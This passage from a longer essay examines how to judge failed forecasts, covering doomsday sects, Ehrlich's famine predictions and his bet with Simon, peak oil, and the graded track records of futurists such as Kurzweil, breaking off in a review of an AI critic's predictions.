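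The sects have one advantage here, because everyone in Missoula knew by the evening of 29 April 1980 that Jensen was wrong, whereas a group that forecasts in probabilities may never get such a clear result. Its members can revise a little each year, each time for a respectable reason, and end up with a belief that evidence can't refute, like the belief that Southcott's child was in heaven. They can avoid this only by naming milestones in advance.

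Sects can rely on argument as forecasters do, although the other difference usually offered is that sects rely on revelation. Martin did rely on revelation, in messages nobody else could check, but Camping had an argument. He dated Noah's flood to 4990 BC, took God's warning to Noah that rain would come in seven days, read each day as a thousand years, and arrived at 2011. Adventists knew the same verses and rejected the conclusion, and no observation could have settled the dispute before the date. An engineer's warning about a bridge is different because even an inspector who thinks the engineer is a fool can check the cables. A forecast based on evidence has to contain steps of this kind, which people outside the group can test and whose results might count against it.

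Some of the sects' habits don't depend on religion and could appear in any group that has staked a lot on a forecast. On the forum, Camping's followers always chose the smallest change that would preserve the prediction. Forecasters do something similar when they move a date back a little without asking whether their reasoning was sound. Members of the Universal Link decided that their event had happened invisibly, and a forecaster can similarly claim to have been right by reading the original words more loosely than anyone did at the time. Martin took the arrival of strangers as confirmation, but some of them were researchers who had come to watch her. New recruits are weak evidence for any view, since they often join because of what the group already says.

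A group's resemblance to a sect does not show that its forecast is wrong. Inferring error from the resemblance would be the Galileo gambit in reverse. Believers in true warnings also gather in groups, give up jobs and quarrel with their families. Every date for the end of the world has failed so far, but most of the groups studied here calculated their dates from scripture or received them in visions. Their record counts against another forecast only if the people making it reached their date in a similar way, so a critic has to examine the method.

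## Forecasts of scarcity: the Ehrlich–Simon bet and peak oil

Camping took his date from the Bible, so nobody could test his method before the day came. People who forecast shortages use figures on population, harvests and oil, which anyone can check. In 1968 the American biologist Paul Ehrlich warned that population growth would cause mass famine within a decade. From the late 1990s a group of retired oil geologists warned that world oil production would soon peak and then decline for good. Both predictions failed, and some of the forecasters still expected events to prove them right.

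### Ehrlich's famines

Ehrlich, who taught at Stanford University, wrote *The Population Bomb* (1968) with his wife Anne. The book predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. He made more predictions over the next few years. *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, an essay that compares an AI critic to Ehrlich, quotes several of them from Ehrlich's Wikipedia page.

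| Year | What Ehrlich predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | India "couldn't possibly feed two hundred million more people by 1980" | India's population doubled over the following decades, and the average Indian ate more |
| 1970 | Within ten years all important sea animals would be extinct, and people would have to leave large stretches of coast because of the smell of dead fish | Fishing fleets depleted many stocks, but nobody had to leave the coasts |
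| 1971 | By 2000 Britain would be a group of poor islands with some 70 million hungry people | Britain had about 59 million people in 2000 and was much richer than in 1971 |

Famines killed many people in the 1970s, including in Bangladesh and Ethiopia, but nowhere near hundreds of millions. Ehrlich admitted some mistakes but kept warning of the same crisis. In 2015 he said his language "would be even more apocalyptic today". He died on 13 March 2026 at 93, according to Stanford's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026).

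Ehrlich's 2015 remark amounts to a claim that he had been early. If he was, population must have been outgrowing the food supply all along, only more slowly than he thought, and the average Indian would have eaten a little less each decade. Instead the average Indian ate more while the population doubled, which is evidence against his claim. A great famine may still come, but if war or climate change causes it, Ehrlich will have predicted it for the wrong reason.

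Others defend Ehrlich by saying that the Green Revolution averted the famine. From the 1960s farmers in India and elsewhere planted new high-yielding wheat and rice, with more fertiliser and irrigation, and harvests rose quickly. Without those crops India might well have gone hungry. But Ehrlich had said that India couldn't possibly feed so many people. That was a claim about what farmers could do, so the larger harvests count against it. His book didn't prompt the new crops either, because plant breeders had begun work on the wheat in the 1940s and India was importing the seed by 1966.

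Some warnings prevent what they predict, but following Ehrlich's advice would have made the famines he predicted more likely. In 1967 he called emergency food aid to India "hopeless" and wanted to stop it. *The Population Bomb* endorsed a proposal by the writers William and Paul Paddock to end aid to countries they thought beyond saving, including India and Egypt. The journalist Dan Gardner argues in *Future Babble* that both countries would almost certainly have had famines if governments had followed the proposal.

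Ehrlich also defended himself by saying he had been right in direction. In 1971 he said he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000. He later agreed that he would have lost, but added that the English were "having all kinds of problems, just like everybody else". Every country has problems every year, so a forecast of problems can't fail. He also took credit for predicting AIDS and global warming. Gardner points out that Ehrlich had expected disease to spread among people weakened by hunger and overcrowding, which has little to do with how AIDS began. His claim about warming is stronger, since he did describe it as one possibility. But he counted the scenarios that came true and left out the ones that didn't, which is survivorship bias.

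Ehrlich was never neglected. He won a MacArthur "genius" award after his best-known predictions had failed, and when he died the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* printed a tribute calling him a "visionary". In *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, Demsas (2026) argues that the tribute should have explained that his vision included pressing India to sterilise men and sending American helicopters to help. The geographer Danny Dorling, in his *Nature* article *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026), also says that Ehrlich's emphasis on population growth influenced oppressive policies.

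### The bet with Julian Simon

Julian Simon, an economist at the University of Maryland, thought that people would always find enough resources. He offered to bet any pessimist that the price of a raw material would fall, and let the pessimist choose the material and any date more than a year away. *Economic Optimism?* (2010), a Post-Gazette column by Simon's friend John Tierney, explains that Simon turned to betting because cheerful statistics never got him onto front pages.

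Ehrlich and Simon could agree on prices as a test because both thought prices measure scarcity. Ehrlich expected a growing population to use up a limited stock of metal, so its price would keep rising. Simon agreed that a shortage raises the price at first. But a high price also gives people a reason to open new mines, use less and find substitutes, and he thought these efforts would eventually bring the price down again.

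Ehrlich consulted two colleagues at Berkeley, John Holdren and John Harte, and chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. On 29 September 1980 he and Simon bet on $200 worth of each, or $1,000 in all. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 ten years later, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay Ehrlich the difference. If they cost less, Ehrlich would pay Simon the difference.

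The world's population grew by more than 800 million in those ten years, and the prices of all five metals fell. According to Reason's *Betting on Cheaper Oil*, the metals lost more than half their value. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

### How much one bet can prove

Simon's win is only weak evidence that resources aren't running out, though many people treat the cheque as proof. Suppose Simon would win 35 percent of such bets if metals were becoming scarcer and 55 percent if they weren't. Someone who thought growing scarcity was 50 percent likely before the bet should then put it at about 39 percent after his win. These percentages are invented, but the true chances of a Simon win in the two cases can't be very far apart, because many things besides scarcity move metal prices over ten years, including recessions, wars, cartels and speculators.

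Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, repeated the bet for each of the 99 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008, using the prices of the same five metals. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 percent of these bets, with an average gain of 12.8 percent. The real bet fell in one of the 15 worst periods for him. They also tried 25-year bets, and he would have won 59.5 percent of those.

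Kiel and colleagues say that Ehrlich would have won most of the bets "by a wide margin", which overstates their result. Their 99 ten-year periods overlap, so a bet that starts in 1950 shares nine years with one that starts in 1951. Only ten separate decades fit into the record. A fair coin lands heads at least six times in ten tosses about 38 percent of the time, so Ehrlich winning 61.6 percent of the periods is weak evidence that the odds favoured him. McClintick and Emmett, whom Kiel and colleagues cite, had earlier counted separate decades and found that Simon would have won five of the ten.

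The average gain is just as sensitive to which periods are included. A 2009 draft by Kiel and colleagues used prices only up to 2007 and put Ehrlich's average gain at 10.5 percent. Adding the single period from 1998 to 2008, when metal prices soared, helped raise it to 12.8 percent.

Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, treated the bet as an investment in which Simon in effect sold metals he did not own, hoping to buy them back for less. *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022) summarises their results. Ehrlich would still have lost if he had bet on a wider range of resources, though perhaps by a few hundred dollars less, because the prices of most raw materials were falling together. Emmett and Grabowski also simulated many possible price histories, and Ehrlich won in 63 percent of them.

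Ehrlich and Simon needed more decades to reduce this kind of noise, but their bet covered only one. They never agreed on terms for a second bet. Even a long series of prices would have tested only part of what Ehrlich believed, since tungsten can become cheaper while people starve. His failed predictions about food count against him far more than losing the bet does.

### Hubbert's curve

Peak oil is the point at which oil production reaches its highest level and begins a lasting decline. In 1956 Marion King Hubbert, a geoscientist at Shell, forecast when the United States would reach it. He started from the fact that the ground holds a limited amount of oil. Output therefore begins at zero, has to end at zero, and can't add up to more than the total. His followers often write the curve in between as an equation:

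output per year = r × Q × (1 − Q ÷ U)

Here Q is the oil that drillers have produced so far, U is the total they will ever produce, and r is the initial growth rate of output. Output is highest when Q is half of U. Anyone who knows U can therefore calculate roughly when the peak will come.

Hubbert used two estimates of total recoverable US oil, 150 and 200 billion barrels, which put the peak of US production at about 1965 or 1970. Production did peak in 1970 and mostly declined for almost four decades. This success made his reputation, but it was a single forecast, and his method did worse for the world. In 1975 he suggested that global production could peak in 1995, but production kept rising after that.

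The weak point was U, the total amount of oil the world will ever produce. Suppose U is 2,000 billion barrels and the world uses 30 billion a year. The peak comes after drillers have produced half of U, or 1,000 billion barrels. If U turns out to be 3,000 billion, the peak comes at 1,500 billion, about 17 years later. An estimate of U includes only the oil that companies know how to extract at a price people will pay, so it rises when drilling improves or oil becomes more expensive.

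### The Oil Drum and the missed dates

In 1998 two retired oil-industry geologists, Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère, updated Hubbert's method in *Scientific American*. They expected world crude oil production to peak around 2004 or 2005, according to *Peak oil, 20 years later* (2019), an article by the Italian chemist Ugo Bardi. Campbell later founded the Association for the Study of Peak Oil. The Fiscal Times' *The Death of Peak Oil* (2013) describes the website The Oil Drum as the public face of the peak-oil community.

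Kyle Saunders, an academic at Colorado State University, and Dave Summers, a mining engineer, started The Oil Drum in April 2005. *The Last Post of The Oil Drum (TOD) an internet energy phenomenon* (2013) reports more than 7,500 articles and 960,000 comments over eight years. The writers included petroleum geologists, an insurance actuary and a former US Air Force intelligence officer. The site wasn't an echo chamber in Nguyen's sense. *Has peak oil peaked?* (Mackenzie, 2013) cites a 2009 survey in which more than a quarter of the readers did not believe that resources would limit economic growth.

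For a few years events seemed to support the geologists. World oil production stalled between 2005 and 2007, and the price soared. Monbiot (2012), in *False Summit*, lists several predicted dates for the peak that then passed. Peak Energy's *Monbiot says he was wrong on peak oil* (2012) includes another in a reply from Jeremy Leggett, who had convened a British industry taskforce on the subject.

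| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Colin Campbell | 1997 | World production peaks before 2010 |
| Kenneth Deffeyes, geophysicist | 2003 | World production peaks in 2004 ("99 per cent confident") |
| T. Boone Pickens, oil tycoon | 2004 | The world never again produces more than 82 million barrels a day |
| Leggett's taskforce | by 2012 | World production is falling by 2015 at the latest |

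World oil supply was 91 million barrels a day in May 2012 and about 103 million in 2024. Deffeyes had put nearly all his probability on one year, so he could hardly claim to have been early. Leggett compared the commentators dismissing peak oil to those who had dismissed warnings of the 2008 financial crash. This is a version of the Galileo gambit that relies on other people having been proved right. To his credit, he also gave a date by which his forecast could be checked.

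### The Simmons–Tierney bet

In August 2005 Matthew Simmons, a Houston investment banker who thought Saudi Arabia was running short of oil, told a magazine that prices would soar. Oil then cost about $65 a barrel. Tierney challenged him to a bet, and Simmons staked $5,000 that the average price in 2010 would be at least $200 in 2005 dollars. Simon's widow Rita took half of Tierney's side of the bet.

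By the summer of 2008 oil had reached $145, and Simmons looked far-sighted. Then the recession came and the price dropped below $50. The average for 2010 was just under $80, or about $71 in 2005 dollars. Simmons had died that August, and his colleagues agreed that he had lost. He would have narrowly won a bet on whether the price would rise, but he had predicted that it would triple.

The economist James Hamilton doubted from the start that the bet showed how confident Simmons was. In Econbrowser's *The PR of PO* (2005) he pointed out that for $5,800 Simmons could buy an option, a right to buy oil later at a fixed price, that would pay $130,000 if oil reached $200 in 2010. The option would return about 22 times its cost, while Tierney was offering even money. Hamilton concluded that Simmons was paying for publicity, because a person who really expected $200 oil would have bought options.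 Some of Hamilton's readers replied that Simmons had staked his reputation and business on the forecast, both worth far more than $5,000.

After the bet ended, David Murphy wrote on The Oil Drum that the economists had been lucky and the scientists unlucky, because many things besides depletion affect prices. Giberson, in *Julian Simon and John Tierney Were Just Lucky, He Guesses*, answered that none of the four men could have assumed that nothing else would change. Murphy had a good case about the metals, as the re-run shows, but a weaker one about oil, since the price in 2010 was barely a third of what Simmons had predicted. Scientific American's *In defense of doom and gloom in an oil-price bet* (2010) offers a different defence, that an oil peak may be unlikely but would do great harm if people ignored the risk. This is a good reason to prepare for a shortage, but it doesn't justify Simmons's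 forecast that one would happen.

### The premise that failed

Oil companies had long known that some shale holds oil that won't flow out by itself. Higher prices made it worth drilling sideways through the rock and cracking it with high-pressure fluid. Monbiot reports that production in North Dakota rose from 100,000 barrels a day in 2005 to 550,000 in January 2012. Even Econbrowser's *The peak in world oil production is yet to come*, a careful review from September 2013, treated shale as a temporary increase that wouldn't change the 1970 peak in American production. American production passed its 1970 level of 9.6 million barrels a day in 2018. In 2025 the US Energy Information Administration reported that it had averaged a record 13.2 million barrels a day in 2024.

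John Michael Greer, a writer who belonged to the movement, identified its mistake in *Why the Peak Oil Movement Failed* (2017). Most members had assumed that geology alone would determine how fast companies extracted the remaining oil. They expected that production would fall, prices would climb, and governments would have to act. Instead, high prices led consumers to use less and producers to open expensive sources such as shale and Canadian oil sands, which brought prices down again by the mechanism Simon had described for metals.

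The peak oil forecasters were partly right. Hamilton's 2013 review found that without shale and oil sands, the world would have produced less crude oil in 2012 than in 2005. Oil from these sources also cost much more to extract. The optimists made mistakes too. Econbrowser's *The death of peak oil* (2013) describes a well-known 2005 forecast that the world's capacity to produce oil would grow by 16 million barrels a day by 2010, but actual production was mostly flat or falling from 2005 to 2009.

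Vaclav Smil, a Canadian energy scientist, did better than either group. In IEEE Spectrum's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalypic Thinking*, he recalls writing in 2006 that the obsession with an imminent peak looked like an "apocalyptic cult". The label was not evidence, but he also correctly predicted that conventional oil would matter less and that other sources would keep large volumes on the market.

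### Who revised, who postponed and who left

Some of the best-informed members changed their minds in public. Euan Mearns, an Oil Drum editor, published *Three Nails in the Coffin of Peak Oil* in 2013, and Stuart Staniford, another early editor, gave up the idea at about the same time. Monbiot, a British environmental journalist, wrote that "we were wrong" and that the real danger was too much oil, which would heat the planet. He also admitted that environmentalists had half wanted a shortage because it might have forced governments to act. Mearns's revised forecast was also wrong. He expected oil to cost between $100 and $150 a barrel, perhaps for decades, but the price fell below $50 within two years.

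Other forecasters moved the date. Fabius Maximus' *Lessons from the hysteria about peak oil (2005-2013)* (2016) lists forecast peaks and notes that several of the forecasters had earlier given different dates. In late 2018 Bardi wrote that shale had delayed the peak by a few years, that the real one now seemed close, and that it would probably go unrecognised when it arrived. This last belief is self-sealing, because if people won't notice the peak, the absence of any sign of it can't count against him. He also wrote that there had been "no solid reason" to reject the peak oil studies, and blamed the rejection on economists, whose theories he thinks leave no room for limits to growth. But production had kept rising, which was a solid reason to reject the studies.

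A third group of members narrowed the claim, saying that *conventional* oil had peaked, or that oil per person had. The first statement has some support, but the economic crisis the movement had predicted depended on total supply. In *A Farewell To The Oil Drum* (2013), an Australian blogger writing as Big Gav conceded that the total was the important number and that it clearly hadn't peaked.

Oil is finite, so production will peak one day. If that happens because drivers have switched to electric cars, the peak oil forecasters won't have been early, since they predicted a shortage.

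Many people simply left. In July 2013, *An End to Eight Years of The Oil Drum* (Rembrandt, 2013) announced that the site would close because it had too few writers and cost too much to run. Commentators elsewhere said that shale had killed it. Salon's *Peak oil's death has been greatly exaggerated* (2013) reported an editor's explanation that most contributors were just burned out. Big Gav had changed jobs, divorced and had children. By his account, none of the peak oil blogs he had known at the start was still publishing, and neither were his favourite blogs on other subjects, so the closure is weak evidence about oil.

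Those who stayed were an unrepresentative sample of the original group. A 2013 press report on Columbia University's energy policy site describes trying to reach Campbell, Laherrère, Deffeyes and other founders and finding closed websites and disconnected phones. Those who replied still believed in the theory, but they tended to have less expertise or had rewritten their claims. Anyone who judged the idea by asking its remaining supporters would have heard more agreement and less knowledge than in 2005. Richard Heinberg, whose book *The Party's Over* had brought many readers to the subject, was still among its leading advocates when Greer wrote. He died in July 2026, according to *Devastating News* (Lerch, 2026).

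Greer thinks that waiting for vindication hurt the peak oil movement more than its failed predictions did. He had written in April 2007 that economic forces would shape oil production, and he wasn't the first to say so. But the organisations were too committed to their forecasts to listen, and they mostly kept their strategy even after the price collapsed in 2008. The American branch of Campbell's association opened a lobbying office in Washington before it had secured long-term funding. The Transition Towns, a network of local groups preparing for life with less oil, asked town councils to approve plans for when nobody could ignore the shortage. Neither had a realistic plan in case that never happened.

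## Grading technology forecasters: Kurzweil, other futurists and an AI sceptic

Anyone could check the peak-oil forecasts against one number, the world's daily oil production. Futurists, who predict how technology will change life over the coming decades, are harder to check because a single book may contain hundreds of predictions, on subjects from telephones to lifespans. Somebody has to decide which ones came true, and the graders disagree widely. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil says 86 percent of his predictions for 2009 were right. In 2022 the software engineer Dan Luu graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions and gave him 7 percent.

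### Luu's review of the futurists

Luu wanted to find out which forecasting methods work. He took his forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid picking people he already knew had been right. He left out a few, such as Stephen Hawking, whose predictions were mostly too distant to grade. All the rest did badly, so for contrast he added some people he remembered as good forecasters.

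He graded predictions as written. If a sentence joined two claims with "and", both had to come true. He dropped predictions he thought too vague, including any that something "may" happen, since those can't be wrong. He was generous in giving credit even when the author's reason was wrong. For example, Patrick Dixon, a British business writer, predicted that software would always have bugs because programmers would be too busy rewriting it for new chips. Software still has bugs, but hardly any of them come from that rewriting.

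| Forecaster | Material graded | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Michio Kaku, physicist | The first part of *Visions* (1997) | 3% |
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | 59 predictions from a Wikipedia list | 7% |
| Patrick Dixon, business writer | *Futurewise* (1998) | 10% |
| Steve Yegge, programmer | Nine predictions from 2004 | 50% |
| Bryan Caplan, economist | 23 bets, by his own count | 100% |

Luu added Yegge and Caplan to the group. He didn't score the other futurists precisely, because their predictions were too vague or too far in the future, but nearly everything he could check was wrong. Gerard O'Neill, for example, expected many space colonies by about 2010.

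The poor forecasters resemble Tetlock's hedgehogs. They applied one or two big ideas everywhere, such as ever-faster growth or the power of quantum physics, and knew little about the subjects they applied them to. Dixon correctly saw that phone lines would get cheaper and concluded that by 2005 homes would have a great many of them. Kurzweil expected computers to improve at an accelerating rate when engineering students were already learning why the improvement would slow down. These forecasters also rarely studied their own mistakes, though Yegge did and thought readers had graded him too generously.

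Luu's better forecasters knew their fields very well. Yegge worked at Amazon and Google, and Luu also praises memos from the 1990s in which Microsoft's leaders foresaw that the web browser would become more important than any operating system. Tetlock had found that experience made no difference to accuracy. Luu thinks his forecasters had an easier task, since they were mostly judging whether an existing trend would continue, while Tetlock's were predicting political events. But Steve Ballmer, who later ran Microsoft, had information as good as his predecessors' and still said the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant share of the market.

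Because Luu chose these people from memory, their scores can't show how common good forecasters are. Luu admits this, but points out that Yegge stayed accurate after Luu first noticed him. Caplan got his perfect score by waiting for someone to make a rash claim and then betting against it. This takes good judgement, but it means he will never foresee a great change until it is nearly certain. A forecaster who attempts difficult predictions can therefore score lower than one who avoids them.

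### One book, several marks

Kurzweil's figure comes from *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), his own review of 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. Peter Diamandis, who had founded Singularity University with him, repeated the result in an article and cited a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions as support.

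Luu graded that list, and more than half of its entries were for 2019, so the 86 percent and the 7 percent cover mostly different predictions. Luu showed that the list didn't support the article. He later implied that he had regraded the 147 predictions behind Kurzweil's own figure, but he hadn't.

The philosopher Stuart Armstrong came closer to a fair comparison. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong 2013), nine volunteers graded 172 predictions for 2009 from the same book. About 42 percent of their marks were "true" or "weakly true" and 46 percent "false" or "weakly false". A second group was harsher, marking 30 percent true and 57 percent false. Armstrong called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

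Even the number of predictions in the book is disputed. Armstrong counted 172 and Kurzweil 147, and IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that Kurzweil earlier counted 108 and judged 102 of them entirely or essentially correct. How a grader divides the text affects the score. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. One of the volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true. The sentence therefore scores one out of two if it is counted as two predictions, and zero out of one if it is counted as one.

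Some entries on Luu's list do overlap with Kurzweil's 147, and they show how two people can look at the same facts and disagree.

| Prediction for 2009 | Kurzweil's view | Luu's view |
|---|---|---|
| Computers range in size from rings, pins and credit cards up to books | Essentially correct, since the iPod nano was not much larger than a credit card and some firms sold wrist computers | Wrong, since only the book-sized ones existed and the prediction covered all the sizes |
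| Displays in glasses put images in front of the user's eyes | Correct, since some army units used them and he never said they would be common | Wrong, since pilots already had such displays in 1999, so limited use was nothing new |

Luu is more convincing about the glasses. If a few military users were enough to make the prediction true, it was true before Kurzweil wrote it. But Luu's strictness can also hide a bold success. Kurzweil predicted that neural networks and genetic algorithms would be in wide use by 2019. Luu marked this wrong because genetic algorithms were not, even though neural networks were, which few people in 1999 would have expected. Luu then observed that Kurzweil's correct predictions were mostly boring ones, such as continued economic growth, but that is partly a result of Luu's strict marking.

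### Credit for being late

Kurzweil used the mark "essentially correct" for predictions that had not come true by the end of 2009 but that he expected to come true within a year or two, so these grades depended on new forecasts. Some of those forecasts were reasonable. He had predicted a supercomputer of a certain speed by 2009, and when he wrote his review IBM was already building one for 2012. But he also gave the mark to a prediction that people would typically have a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He got close to a dozen by counting the printer on the desk and the separate processors inside each device.

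Kurzweil's argument for giving credit to late predictions is better than some of his examples. In 2002 he bet Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges could not reliably tell it from a person in conversation. If a computer first passes in 2033, Kapor will win the bet. But Kurzweil points out that his critics say he is wrong by decades or centuries, not by four years. If so, a pass in 2033 would be much closer to his forecast than to theirs.

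This is a good reason to compare forecasters with their rivals as well as with the actual dates. The comparison works for a forecast 27 years ahead when the rivals have committed to a much later date. It works less well for a ten-year forecast that is three years late, because a cautious rival may have predicted exactly that. The late event must also happen for the reason the forecaster gave.

Some of Kurzweil's predictions have aged well by this test. He wrote that by 2019 computers would be making their own art and music in every field of the arts. Luu judged in 2022 that this had not been close to true in 2019, but by 2026 was writing that AI-generated video had taken over a good deal of low-budget film work. Kurzweil had expected neural networks and cheap computing power to bring this about, so he was early in the strict sense. In 2020 a reader of Armstrong's results noticed that Kurzweil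 overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software, a difference hidden by a single percentage for all his predictions.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) reached a much kinder verdict than Luu did. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. The economist Tyler Cowen had replied by asking how good past thinkers were at predicting the future, excluding those famous for being right.

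Karnofsky therefore chose the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for something other than forecasting. He asked a consultancy, Arb Research, to find and grade the predictions in their nonfiction. Arb searched about a third of it and graded each prediction as right, wrong, or ambiguous or a near miss. It also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something generally known, to 5, for something that no trend pointed to. The table covers predictions made at least 30 years ahead.

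| | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 23 | 129 | 19 |
| Wrong | 29 | 148 | 41 |
| Ambiguous or near miss | 14 | 48 | 7 |
| Share right, leaving out the unclear ones | 44% | 47% | 32% |
| Share right, counting the unclear ones as wrong | 35% | 40% | 28% |
| Share right among difficult predictions, leaving out the unclear ones | 48% | 58% | 6% |

Asimov impressed Karnofsky most. In 1964 he predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents and books on telephone screens. In the same essay he wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke's hits seemed less impressive, since many amounted to saying that progress would not be too exciting. Heinlein did badly, and some of his successes were predictions that people would not do impossible things such as travel in time. He got credit for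 saying that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, but elsewhere he had predicted that medicine would conquer it, so one of the two predictions was bound to be right.

Luu has two main objections. First, he would have refused to grade many of the predictions that Arb marked as right. One said that society "may well" use computers to foster creativity, which would be true whatever happened. Second, most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb gave them the average timespan of the same author's dated predictions. An undated prediction can hardly be late, whereas Kurzweil lost many of his points for getting dates wrong.

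The other objection is that Karnofsky "rounds up", meaning that he reads ambiguous evidence in favour of his conclusion. Volunteers had also graded 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. Luu says Karnofsky took 12 percent of them to be true, a figure that comes from adding up all the volunteers' votes. Luu instead averaged the votes on each prediction and found that three, or about 3 percent, rounded to "true". But a prediction needs near-unanimous votes to count as true by his method. If eight out of ten people mark a prediction 1 (true) and two mark it 5 (false), the average is 1.8, which rounds to "weakly true". Karnofsky, going by the total votes, says Kurzweil did much worse for 2019 than for 2009, and calls the overall record between "mediocre" and "fine".

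The way each man chose his forecasters probably affected his results, though neither chose them for their accuracy. People get onto a list of futurists by making dramatic predictions, which usually fail. Science-fiction writers may stay famous partly because their ideas of the future haven't come to look silly, so Asimov and Clarke could be better forecasters than the average thoughtful writer of their time.

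### Why the marks differ so much

Suppose a futurist made 100 predictions. Ten came true as written and on time, 20 were half true, 20 came true several years late, 30 did not come true at all, and 20 were too vague to judge.

| Grader | Counts as right | Leaves out | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | The 10 that came true on time | The 20 vague ones | 10 of 80 (13%) |
| Moderate | The 10 on time and the 20 late ones | The 20 vague and 20 half-true ones | 30 of 60 (50%) |
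| Generous | Everything except the 30 failures | Nothing | 70 of 100 (70%) |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, none of the graders has made a factual mistake. A score means little unless the grader states these rules, and even then it doesn't reflect how difficult the predictions were. Arb tried to measure difficulty, but its graders already knew what had happened, and a prediction that came true can look obvious afterwards.

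Karnofsky also separates accuracy from confidence. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a well-known set of forecasts, *The Year 2000*, and later graders judged about 45 percent of them accurate. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, thinks Kahn and Wiener presented their forecasts as 90 to 95 percent likely, which would make them badly overconfident. Karnofsky agrees, but thinks getting 45 percent of interesting forecasts right still shows some foresight. If Kahn and Wiener had given each forecast a 45 percent chance, they would have been well calibrated.

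Muehlhauser gave a more general impression in *Futurism's Track Record*, after reading many old predictions. He thinks educated opinion almost always underestimates what technology will be able to do. Futurists judge this much better, but often expect things too soon and are as bad as everyone else at predicting social effects and which products will sell. One reader gave the example of airships. People had the idea in the seventeenth century and flew one in the nineteenth, but almost everyone who predicted how airships would change the world was wrong.

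This fits most of what Luu and Arb found, and Dixon's phone lines are a good example of a correct trend with the wrong consequence. But claims about feasibility are easier to get right than claims about dates. A forecast that something will happen by 2010 is wrong if it hasn't happened by the end of that year, but a forecast that it will be possible one day is wrong only if somebody proves it impossible. For technologies that nobody has yet shown to be possible or impossible, Muehlhauser looked at whether informed opinion was moving towards the futurists. That is a sensible way to guess, but it gives the futurists credit before anyone knows whether they were right.

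### A test for forecasts that keep moving

Kurzweil's forecast about human lifespans is easier to judge because he gave a date and later moved it. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years, or by about 2011, medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. At that rate, people would on average stop getting closer to death, and their lifespans would have no fixed limit. Luu found that by 2016 Kurzweil was predicting this change for 2029.

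The date had moved 18 years in 15 years. Dividing the first number by the second gives a slip rate:

slip rate = (new date − old date) ÷ years between the two forecasts = 18 ÷ 15 = 1.2

A slip rate of zero means the forecast is on schedule. Between zero and one, the forecast is late but the event is still getting closer. At one, the event stays the same distance away, and above one it recedes. Kurzweil's predicted lifespan milestone was ten years away in 2001 and thirteen years away in 2016. At that rate, his forecast in 2026 would be for 2041.

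For comparison, suppose an engineer predicts that a bridge will fall in year 10, then in year 5 changes the date to year 12. Her slip rate is 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4. She now expects to wait seven years, and each year that passes shortens the wait by 0.6 of a year. If the date keeps slipping at the same rate, the bridge will fall in about 12 more years (7 ÷ 0.6), around year 17. Her first date was wrong, but her forecasts are converging on year 17.

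Two forecasts are not many to calculate a rate from, and "within ten years" is vague. A high slip rate also isn't always a sign of bad reasoning. Someone who gives an event the same chance of happening each year will expect about the same wait however much time has passed. Kurzweil couldn't use this defence, because he said he read his dates off smooth curves that allowed "remarkable precision", and a precise curve wouldn't give a later date each time.

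His starting figures were also too high. He wrote in 2001 that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year. Luu puts the gain at about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with much of the worldwide gain coming from poorer countries catching up. Anyone could have checked the forecast in 2006, when a gain doubling smoothly from half a year over ten years should have reached about 0.7 years. But gains had been roughly steady since 1950 and, if anything, were shrinking.

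In 2001 Kurzweil called the lengthening of life "another one of those exponential trends". In his 2010 review he reached the same conclusion for a different reason. He wrote that medical progress had been linear until then, because it had depended on accidental discoveries, and would become exponential now that biologists could read the genome. His current date is three years away, so it hasn't failed yet, but the method he used to choose it has already produced one failed prediction.

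### An AI sceptic's record

People who expect too little of technology can make the same mistakes. Ed Zitron, a writer and podcaster who runs a public-relations firm, is one of the most widely quoted critics of the AI industry. Luu graded his predictions in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026). Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of them, read the posts it linked to, and dropped any predictions that couldn't have turned out wrong. He found that Zitron had been wrong about nearly everything that had come due.

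He worked through one example in detail. In a talk in November 2024, Zitron called Meta, which owns Facebook, "kind of a dying company". Zitron said the big technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, no longer knew how to grow and were forcing AI into their products out of desperation.

| Company | Revenue, 2023 | Revenue, 2025 | Operating profit, 2023 | Operating profit, 2025 | Revenue growth, first half of 2026 |
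|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $135bn | $201bn | $47bn | $83bn | 30% |
| Alphabet (Google) | $307bn | $403bn | $84bn | $129bn | 23% |
| Microsoft | $228bn | $305bn | $101bn | $143bn | 18% |

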